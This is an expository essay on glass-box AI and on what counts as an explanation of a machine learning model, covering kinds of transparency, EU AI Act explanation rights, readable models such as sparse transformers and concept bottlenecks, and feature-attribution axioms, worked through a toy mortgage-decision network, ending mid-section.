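# Glass-box AI and the definition of explanation for machine learning models

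## What a glass box is, and what an explanation of a model has to explain

A glass-box AI system is one whose internal workings people can read, understand and check. Its opposite is a black box, which people know only by feeding it inputs and observing its outputs. The language models behind today's chatbots are black boxes in practice, even to the companies that train them. In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model shows a particular behaviour, meaning a pattern in its outputs, on a particular set of inputs. Researchers want such accounts but disagree about what they must contain and how to tell good ones from bad ones, and some have tried to settle this with exact definitions.

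### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation. Its inputs are numbers that stand for a picture, a text or a loan application. The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, its weights, adds up the results, and repeats this several times. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and the last ones are its output. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. During training, a procedure called gradient descent sets the weights automatically. It compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

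A toy case shows why possession of the weights is less than it sounds. Imagine a bank that decides on mortgages with a network of two inputs: $p$, the monthly payment as a share of the applicant's income, and $v$, the loan as a share of what the property would fetch in a forced sale. The network computes two activations,

$h_1 = \max(0,\ p)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\ p - v + 0.4)$,

and then the output $s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$. The bank refuses the loan if $s$ is zero or more. Counting the zeros, the whole network consists of nine fixed numbers, and anyone who holds them can work out any decision. An applicant with $p = 0.35$ and $v = 0.8$ gets $h_1 = 0.35$, $h_2 = 0$ and $s = 0.05$, so the bank refuses.

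By this arithmetic, the bank refuses exactly those applicants whose payments are at least 30% of income and whose loan is at least 70% of the property's value, because the output $s$ always equals the smaller of $p - 0.3$ and $v - 0.7$. Few people would see this one-sentence rule from the nine numbers without doing some algebra. A large language model has billions of weights, and no one knows beforehand whether a comparably short description of its behaviour exists.

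Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe interpretability as reversing the usual order of science. A physicist observes the weather and looks for the mathematics that describes it, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with complete, exact mathematics and has to experiment to find out what it means. They locate the gap in understanding using David Marr's three levels of analysis for information-processing machines, which are the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Access to the weights gives more or less everything at the level of implementation but, on its own, little at the other two. This is partly because the variables that matter in a network's computation are usually not single weights or neurons, so researchers have to posit them, much as physicists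 posited subatomic particles.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression. An idealised pendulum's equation and starting position replace an endless table of measurements, and the one-sentence mortgage rule does the same for a table of decisions. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

One way to find such structure is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see its effect. Suppose we force $h_2$ to zero in the mortgage network. The output becomes $p - 0.3$, and the bank refuses everyone whose payments reach 30% of income, however valuable the house. So $h_2$ produces the exemption for well-secured loans. A researcher might call the path from the inputs through $h_2$ to the output a circuit, meaning a part of a network that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour.

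### Three uses of the term

The bank could have avoided the algebra by using a small decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a sequence of questions. The tree might first ask whether the payment is under 30% of income, and grant the loan if it is. If not, it would grant the loan only if the amount is under 70% of the property's value. Such a tree is a glass box by construction. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such models self-interpretable, because the model is its own explanation. The report contrasts them with post-hoc explanations, which people produce after training for models that weren't built to be readable, often with separate software that only needs to query the model and collect its answers.

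Researchers can also turn a network into a glass box later by reverse-engineering it completely, which means working out what its activations stand for and how each step uses them. The algebra above does this for nine numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out to define, is the attempt to do the same for real networks, which they say remain hard to understand despite the perfect access. An explanation produced this way is still post-hoc, but unlike many post-hoc explanations, it has to describe the mechanism.

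The term "glass box" has a third use, which doesn't require looking inside the system. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a boundary around the system where inputs and outputs are checked. In the interpretation stage, the people responsible translate a value such as fairness into norms, and the norms into requirements on inputs and outputs that a machine can check. In the observation stage, a monitor, a simulation or a formal proof checks whether the system meets those requirements. The paper's worked example is also a mortgage system. Fairness between bank and customer might become the norm that the bank grants any loan whose monthly payments stay under 30% of expected income. Fairness between customers might mean that two people get the same decision if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes are within $100 of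 each other, and their loans are within $5,000. Privacy might mean that the bank asks only for information the tax agency already has.

These translations are contestable, as Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge, because whoever decides which customers count as similar can bias the result. Some requirements are also hard to monitor. Capping the interest rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate normally works, but the cap falls to zero when the central bank's rate does. Comparing each decision with every earlier one is very slow. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept these problems because a system's internals are often unavailable, and because society already governs opaque people and companies through audits and contracts.

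The mortgage tree and the mortgage network make the same decision on every application, so a monitor that checks only inputs and outputs could not tell them apart. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider this an advantage because the same checks can cover very different systems. For the same reason, their glass box can certify that a decision stayed within bounds without explaining how the system reached it. A system that passes these checks may therefore still be a black box by the definition at the start of this section.

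Some recent work mixes these ideas. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) uses the name "Glassbox" for a framework with a readable layer of probabilistic reasoning. This layer is a Bayesian network whose structure people specify and can challenge. The paper warns that if the people in charge of the layer get it wrong, the error spreads unnoticed, and that institutions may give the orderly reasoning traces more authority than a language model's bare output.

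### Kinds of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three properties that "readable" can refer to, and the mortgage tree can be used to examine them.

Simulatability is the strictest. A model has it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The two-question tree easily meets this standard. Lipton noticed that for trees the property can refer to either the size of the whole model or the work needed for one decision, and the first can grow much faster than the second. A tree with twenty questions on each path can have over a million endpoints. An applicant could follow their own path through it in a few minutes, but no one could hold the whole tree in mind.

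A model is decomposable if each of its parts, including each input, has an intuitive meaning. The tree's question "Is the payment under 30% of income?" meets this requirement, but the tree would no longer be decomposable if its first question were about "engineered feature 17". A model can also be simulatable without being decomposable. A patient person can simulate the mortgage network on paper, but $h_2$ subtracts a property ratio from an income ratio and adds 0.4, and it's hard to say in plain words what the result represents. Lipton also warned against trusting parts that merely look meaningful. For example, in a linear model, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

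Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, not the finished model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning has no such guarantee, and neither do many decision trees, because the common tree-growing programs choose one question at a time and never revise it. So the mortgage tree could be fully simulatable and decomposable and still come from a procedure that guarantees little about the next tree it grows.

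Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. That seems right, so "use a decision tree" is a poor definition of a glass box. He also observed that people have none of these kinds of transparency. They give post-hoc explanations of their decisions, which may have little to do with the process that produced them.

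### What a definition has to fix

If the type of model doesn't determine whether people understand it, their understanding depends on the explanation. Any definition of explanation has to specify six things, and the mortgage network shows how each one changes what counts as an explanation.

- The model. The network produces a score, and a separate cut-off turns the score into a refusal. An explanation of the score alone leaves the cut-off out. Phillips and colleagues go much wider and allow explanations of a system's "process", which for them includes its documentation and the data its developers used.
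- The behaviour. One refused applicant wants to know about one refusal, which calls for what the field terms a local explanation. An auditor wants the pattern across all applicants, a global one.
- The range of inputs. Suppose that everyone in the bank's records borrowed less than 70% of the property's value. On those records, "the network grants every application" is a perfect account, and it fails on the first applicant who borrows 70% or more and whose payments also reach 30% of income.
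- The form. It could be a rule, a score for each input, a set of similar past cases, a circuit or a proof.
- The audience. The nine numbers may satisfy an engineer who wants to rebuild the system. They are useless to most people who want a house.
- The measure of success. The tree predicts every decision of the network, so as an account of outputs it is flawless. Yet no activation in the network checks the 30% limit by itself, as the tree's first question does. Whether the tree explains the network depends on whether faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model does, covers only outputs or also internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the steps.

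Two people who leave these choices open can look at the same network, offer incompatible explanations, and both be right by their own standards.

### Official demands for explanation

Regulators and standards bodies have asked for explanations for years, mostly without making these choices. The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues proposes four principles for any system meant to be explainable. The system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation), the intended recipients should understand them (meaningful), and they should correctly reflect how the system produced its output (explanation accuracy). The system should also operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits). For example, a bird species classifier that is shown an apple should report that it found no bird.

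Phillips and colleagues deliberately kept the definition of explanation broad. The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false statement about the mortgage network would satisfy it. The other principles are meant to rule out such statements, but they don't include a fixed test. What counts as meaningful depends on the audience and the purpose. How accurate an explanation must be depends on how much detail the audience can use, and metrics for accuracy "may not be universal or absolute". Their example of a good explanation with almost no detail is a tornado warning, which tells people to take action because of a tornado but not why forecasters expect one. This breadth is defensible in a document meant as a roadmap for later measurement. But developers who wanted to know whether a particular explanation of a particular model passes would have to supply the range of inputs, the form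 and the measure of success themselves.

The European Union's AI Act makes this demand a legal requirement. It distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use.

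Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person subject to a decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. It excludes one item on that list, which the law firm Steptoe describes as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

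An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the block of rules that contains Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I. Article 86 is in a chapter outside that block, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

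Neither article specifies what form the explanation must take or how to test whether it is correct. Lipton raised this problem in 2016 about an earlier European right to explanation, asking how anyone could show that such an explanation was correct and not merely soothing. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, gives a partial answer for Article 86, saying that what people learn must enable them to challenge the decision effectively.

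The mortgage network refused the applicant, whose payments were 35% of her income and whose loan was 80% of the property's value. The bank could tell her that her payments are too high, or that the loan is too large for the property. Each statement is true in the sense that lowering that figure alone to just under its limit would have reversed the decision, but each leaves out the other change that would have worked. The bank could also give her the full rule, which would serve her best if she wanted to contest the refusal or apply again. Or it could give her the nine numbers, which are complete, but she would probably learn nothing from them. Article 86 seems to exclude the nine numbers as unclear, and it provides no obvious way to choose among the other explanations.

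## Models built to be readable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should use readable models, like the two-question mortgage tree, when their decisions can seriously harm people, as in bail, medicine and credit. How widely her advice applies depends on whether people can build readable models for pictures and language as well as for tables of facts about applicants.

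### The case against explaining black boxes

By an explanation, Rudin means a second model that imitates most of what the black box outputs. Her main argument is that any explanation that still needs the black box must be wrong somewhere, because if the imitation were perfect, the bank could use it instead of the black box. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, one applicant in ten gets a false explanation and has no way of knowing it.

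An imitation can also match the black box's predictions while relying on different variables. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race, and that race only appeared to matter because it correlates with age and criminal history.

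These arguments work well against imitations but less well against an account of a network's internal steps, which can be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin also criticizes explanations for what they omit. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's output, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog.

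Rudin also has practical worries about COMPAS, which needs more than 130 answers per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, nearly three in four forms contain an error, and a defendant can't easily find out how the error affected the score. COMPAS also doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account. Judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it's missing, which they could see if the model were readable.

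### Rules and sums

The case for readable models would be weak if they were much less accurate than other models. Rudin argues that they don't have to be, and gives a list of three rules as an example. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

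A program called CORELS found the list by searching for the one that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are computationally hard in general, which is one reason people settle for black boxes. On the Florida data, however, CORELS proved its answer optimal in under a minute.

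The comparison with COMPAS provides little evidence about whether three rules could match a deep network, because COMPAS was never a complicated learned model. As Rudin notes, experts designed it around surveys, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The result does suggest that the courts gained no accuracy from the model's secrecy.

Additive models are a better test. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the readings. The explainable boosting machine, a common version, also allows some pairs of inputs to have a joint term:

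$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[y]$ is the predicted average outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is a probability. The function $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, usually the logarithm of the odds. The training software builds each $f$ from many small decision trees that use only that function's input or pair of inputs, then merges the trees into a single curve or grid.

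Suppose the bank uses such a model to predict defaults, and every applicant starts at $-3.0$. For one applicant, payments at 35% of income add 0.9, a loan at 80% of the property's value adds 0.5, and the combination adds another 0.4. The total is $-1.2$, which corresponds to a default probability of about 23%. If she reduced her payments to 25% of income, where the curve's value is $-0.3$ and the joint term is zero, the total would be $-2.8$ and the probability about 6%. The bank can show her this sum, which is exactly what the model computed, so the explanation is faithful to the model.

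The curves still need careful reading. If payments and loan sizes usually rise together, the training procedure can attribute the same risk to either curve, so two equally accurate models may show different inputs as important. Models with many inputs are also hard to read. A model with 130 inputs has 130 curves and 8,385 possible pairs of inputs, so the software has to keep only a few pairs for a person to be able to look at all of those it keeps.

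In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to predict credit default with a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that the readable models performed no worse than the black boxes. The result is better evidence than the COMPAS comparison because entrants could use any learned model.

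Rudin also offers a conjecture about why this should happen often. It concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. Because data are finite, they usually don't determine a single best model, and different kinds of model often score about the same. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This argument doesn't establish that the set of good models of English contains a simple one.

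### Where the tables end

One objection to Rudin is that nearly all of her evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something. She partly concedes this when she says the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth "particularly when the data are structured", with meaningful features. Her project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid shows how much effort it can take to meet that condition. The raw material included free-text repair tickets and cable records from as early as the 1890s. Her team turned it into a dataset by hand, doing the work that a deep network does for pictures and text. After that, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while improving the data helped a lot.

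For images, Rudin points to networks with a prototype layer, which she and her colleagues helped develop. During training, the layer picks out parts of the training images as typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and classifies it using a weighted sum of the similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. A person can read the weighted sum and see which patch the network matched to which prototype. But ordinary deep layers compute the similarities, so it remains unclear why a patch counts as similar to a sparrow's throat and not, say, to a certain kind of background blur.

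Concept bottleneck models use concepts instead of prototypes. One network, $g$, takes the input and outputs a value for each of several concepts that people have named in advance. A second, simpler model, $f$, makes the prediction from those values alone, so that $y = f(g(x))$. If $f$ is a short list of rules or an additive model, anyone can follow how it gets from the concepts to the prediction. People can also correct the concept values. For example, a loan officer who sees "stable employment: 0.2" for a tenured professor can change the value to 1 and see how this affects the decision. The drawbacks are that people have to label the concepts in the training examples and that $g$ remains a black box.

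The bottleneck can also leak information that its concepts don't name. Suppose the bank's $g$ reads application letters and scores stable employment between 0 and 1, and the developers train $f$ and $g$ together to predict past decisions. If those decisions depended on the applicant's neighbourhood, training can encode the neighbourhood in the employment score. Two people with identical jobs might get 0.62 and 0.68, and $f$ might refuse anyone below 0.65. An auditor would read "probably in stable employment" in both files and conclude that employment decided the matter. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 makes leakage harder but doesn't rule it out, and it discards real uncertainty. Ten yes-or-no concepts can still form 1,024 patterns, and a few wrong answers in the right places can encode other information.

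A concept bottleneck is readable only if each concept encodes what its name describes and nothing else, which nobody can check by reading $f$.

### Transformers with few connections

Readable models are harder still to build for language. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Manuele Leonelli objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between a black box and a readable model, and that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." One response is to change the language model itself.

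Most language models are transformers. A transformer treats text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Its layers read these lists and add to the numbers in them. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the other layers work on each token separately. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so almost everything is connected to everything else.

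In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and removed most of the models' connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

To test whether this made the models more readable, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (roughly, single activations) that could perform it. The search switches nodes off by freezing them at their average value, and it penalises both errors and the number of nodes left on. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well.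 When the researchers disabled only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task got much worse, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model predicts.

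Gao and colleagues used the circuit for nested lists to predict mistakes nobody had looked for. To determine whether to close one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the text so far. A high average indicates a nested list. If this explanation is right, stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the model close two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes only one. Both predictions were correct, which is some reason to trust the explanation. The long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

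Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also have trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" activation in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

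Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple English stories and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then gave the search a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, in which a clause about a man should be followed by "is" and a clause about a woman by "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with "he" and "she". It seems the search can build a mechanism that wasn't in the model if it has enough nodes to switch off.

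In another test, the model had to pick "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the examples used for the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 runs that did well on these examples. Many of those runs found circuits that used only the second name, which failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have been relying on that method. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he suspects that averages would have given more faithful but much larger circuits.

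One way around the search is to ask about single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, give an exact criterion for when a weight is readable. They delete the weight, see where in a body of text the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to describe those places in a short Python function. Then they test the description in two ways. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when they restore the weight only where the description applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when they restore it only everywhere else. The weight passes if

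$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse}) \ge 0.75$$

and the description applies to at most half of the text. The last condition is there because "always" would otherwise be a perfect description of every weight.

Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's average error by 0.0010. Restoring it only after speech verbs like "shouted" removes 0.0008 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else removes 0.0001. Recovery is then 0.8, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. The weight passes, and its description is "matters after speech verbs".

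On new text, 15% of the surviving weights in a model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's. The figures were 1.5% for a dense model with the same design as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training therefore makes models substantially more readable, though about 85% of the surviving weights failed even in the best model, which was built to be readable. Some may have failed because the language model that writes the descriptions described them poorly. But the criterion is also generous, because a passing description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

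### A readable layer beside the model

Leonelli's Glassbox Framework leaves the language model unchanged but uses a Bayesian network to make the decision. The network is a diagram of named variables, with arrows showing the dependencies between them and a table of probabilities for each variable. The language model reads the documents and proposes values for the variables, and the network calculates what follows from them. The experts and legal authorities responsible for the network must approve any change to it.

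His example is an application for a welfare benefit. The language model classifies the applicant as unemployed with high confidence, but it also finds weak signs of a regular income. The network contains an arrow from employment to income, so it gives this combination a low probability, and the system runs the language model again on the bank statements and employer references. This second reading finds no income. The network then calculates a 0.87 probability of eligibility and lists the conditions that produced it. A rejected applicant can dispute one of these conditions, such as her record of contributions.

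The network treats the language model's reports as uncertain evidence. Suppose the rest of the file makes it 20% likely that the applicant has an income, or odds of 1 to 4, and the language model reports an income. If such a report is four times as likely when there is an income as when there isn't, the odds rise to 1 to 1 and the probability to 50%. Treating the report as certain would have raised the probability to 100%. The ratio, four in this example, is hard to obtain. Language models assign probabilities to tokens, and Leonelli acknowledges that no one has a sound way to convert those into the ratios the network needs.

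This is another concept bottleneck, with a language model as $g$ and a Bayesian network as $f$, and the language model is the opaque part. Leonelli describes a possible serious failure in which a reading system misses the phrases that signal a legally important condition so consistently that the network rates the condition as more probable when the evidence for it is absent. Nothing in the network's structure would reveal the problem. His comparison table therefore seems too generous in crediting the framework with stability across similar inputs. The network gives the same answer to the same evidence, but a reworded letter could lead the language model to supply different evidence.

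The benefit case is hypothetical, and Leonelli calls the framework a research direction, not a finished system, so its accuracy and running cost can't yet be compared with those of the sparse transformers. The framework's appeal is that the language model can be arbitrarily large, because nobody is trying to read it.

### What the names refer to

Leonelli's proposal depends on the names in the diagram. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that such names are worth very little. He takes a standard textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of these makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The names make the diagram look clear, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If "sprinkler" and "rain" are replaced with random strings, every calculation comes out the same, but a reader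 can no longer tell what the model is about, because the same diagram could equally describe someone's sleep.

Wentworth thinks interpretability consists of connecting the things inside a model to things in the world. Researchers make this kind of progress when they find a neuron that responds to trees and nothing else. To do the same for a Bayesian network, they would have to ignore the label "tree" on a node and work out from the node's behaviour whether it tracks trees. He thinks they are no better at this than at reading neurons. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because neurons at least have no labels to make people think they understand them.

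A reviewer of the post agreed with the point but found the title too strong, because size matters too. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. But if the models have a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, neither is readable, and the difference in size hardly helps. The reviewer preferred a title saying that such systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

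It also matters how the value behind each name is produced. In the mortgage tree, "payment as a share of income" is an accurate label because a clerk divides one documented figure by another, and anyone can check the division. In a concept bottleneck or in Leonelli's framework, a trained network fills in the value, and the label describes only what the designers hoped the network would learn. Wentworth's argument seems to me right about labels for learned values and mostly wrong about labels for calculated ones, which would explain why Rudin's examples look so convincing and why they are so hard to extend to text.

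### What a clean learner fills up with

The remaining hope is to write the whole learning system so cleanly that people understand it from the start. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, doubts that this would achieve much. He thinks a fairly short program for general intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and rewrite itself until the result looked like noise. In Lipton's terms, the learning algorithm would be transparent, but the finished model would not.

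Wyeth calls this intuitive speculation and gives four reasons for it. In deep learning, simple training code already produces complex transformers. Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. If understanding something means compressing it, then a perfect understanding has no patterns left to compress and looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Finally, Blum's speedup theorem shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless series of faster ones, so the search for a single elegant solution may never end.

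One commenter supported him by asking whether the source code of the imagined clean system would state that tyres are usually black. If so, the code would also have to contain countless other facts, which would make it enormous and unreadable. If not, the system would have to learn such facts. Its code might then be simple, but the code that trained GPT-3 was also simple.

Other commenters disagreed. One argued that programs can keep much of their structure while they learn if the programming language lets people add programs together and break them down again, although a transparent structure might still produce unpredictable behaviour. Another pointed out that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures, if not all of them. A third disputed the use of Blum's theorem. The ever-faster algorithms in its proof rely on stored answers that no program could compute in general, and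 a fastest algorithm does exist among those that mathematicians can prove correct from the standard axioms.

Legg's theorem is also too weak to support Wyeth's conclusion. It implies that a capable predictor must be long, but people can still look things up in something long, such as an encyclopaedia. Only maximally compressed content has to look like noise, so a learner could compress its contents less and keep them organized. The sparse transformers do roughly this, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Developers therefore have a strong reason to drop the constraint, since they would get a more capable model for the same money.

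## Axioms for scoring input features

When nobody can read a model, a common substitute is to score how much each input feature contributed to one output. A feature attribution method is a function that takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns one score per feature, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a second input to compare with $x$, such as an average customer or an all-black picture.

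Any list of numbers fits this definition, so researchers have narrowed it with axioms, exact properties that every acceptable method must have. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace them to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, and to a 2017 paper on neural networks by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. The usual axioms are these:

- Completeness. The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$.
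- Dummy, which some papers call sensitivity. If changing feature $j$ never changes the output, whatever the other features are, then $\phi_j = 0$.
- Symmetry. If swapping features $j$ and $k$ never changes the output, and the two have equal values in $x$ and equal values in $x'$, then $\phi_j = \phi_k$.
- Linearity. For any two models $f$ and $g$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$, $\phi(af + bg) = a\,\phi(f) + b\,\phi(g)$.
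- Implementation invariance. Two models that give the same output on every input get the same scores.

The mortgage tree and the mortgage network refuse exactly the same applicants but reach their decisions by different steps. A method that satisfies the last axiom must give both models' decisions the same scores, so the scores cannot reflect how those steps differ.

### The Shapley value

The first four axioms leave only one possible method once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. A simple choice is to give absent features their baseline values. Let $u(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's, minus $f(x')$. With $N$ as the set of all features, the Shapley value is

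$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[u(S \cup \{j\}) - u(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $j$ joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ in a random order. So the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution when the features switch one at a time, in random order, from the baseline's values to the applicant's.

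The proof that no other scores satisfy the axioms starts with functions $u$ that equal 1 if every feature in some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives features outside $T$ a score of 0, and symmetry and completeness make the features in $T$ share the 1 equally. Every possible $u$ is a weighted sum of such functions in exactly one way, so linearity determines all the other scores.

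The mortgage network's output $s$ is the smaller of $p - 0.3$ (payments) and $v - 0.7$ (loan). The refused applicant has $p = 0.35$, $v = 0.8$ and $s = 0.05$. Suppose the baseline is a customer with $p = 0.2$, $v = 0.5$ and $s = -0.2$, so the two features' scores must add up to the difference in output, 0.25. If we switch the payments to the applicant's value first, $s$ doesn't change, and switching the loan then adds the whole 0.25. If we switch the loan first, it adds 0.1 and the payments then add 0.15. Averaging over the two orders gives a score of 0.075 for the payments and 0.175 for the loan.

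An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $u$, so it is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, therefore usually relies on sampling, though it has a faster exact method for models made of decision trees.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's method, Integrated Gradients, moves all the features at once, along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

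$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

The derivative is the model's slope in feature $j$, or how fast the output changes when only that feature changes. The formula adds up these slopes along the line. At each point, multiplying each feature's slope by the feature's rate of movement and summing over the features gives the output's rate of change. Integrating that rate gives the total change in output, so the method is complete. Any other path between the same endpoints would also give complete scores, but it could divide the total differently among the features. Within the class of methods that Sundararajan and his co-authors considered, only the straight line satisfies symmetry and the related axioms.

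For the mortgage applicant, $s$ depends only on the loan along the first two-thirds of the line and only on the payments along the last third. The loan therefore gets $0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.2$ and the payments get $0.15 \times 1/3 = 0.05$.

Both methods give the loan most of the credit, yet at the applicant's own position $s$ responds only to the payments. Any reduction in her payments lowers $s$, but borrowing less has no effect until the loan falls below 75% of the property's value. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the bank compares her with a customer who has $p = 0.1$ and $v = 0.75$, whose output is also $-0.2$, both methods give the payments the whole 0.25 and the loan nothing.

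### Two banks with the same scores

The bank's decision depends on two yes-or-no features. Let $x_1 = 1$ if the payments are at least 30% of income and $x_2 = 1$ if the loan is at least 70% of the property's value. The bank refuses if both are 1, so its rule is AND, which equals $x_1x_2$. A stricter bank might refuse if either is 1, so its rule would be OR, which equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The applicant is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$, a customer whom both banks would accept.

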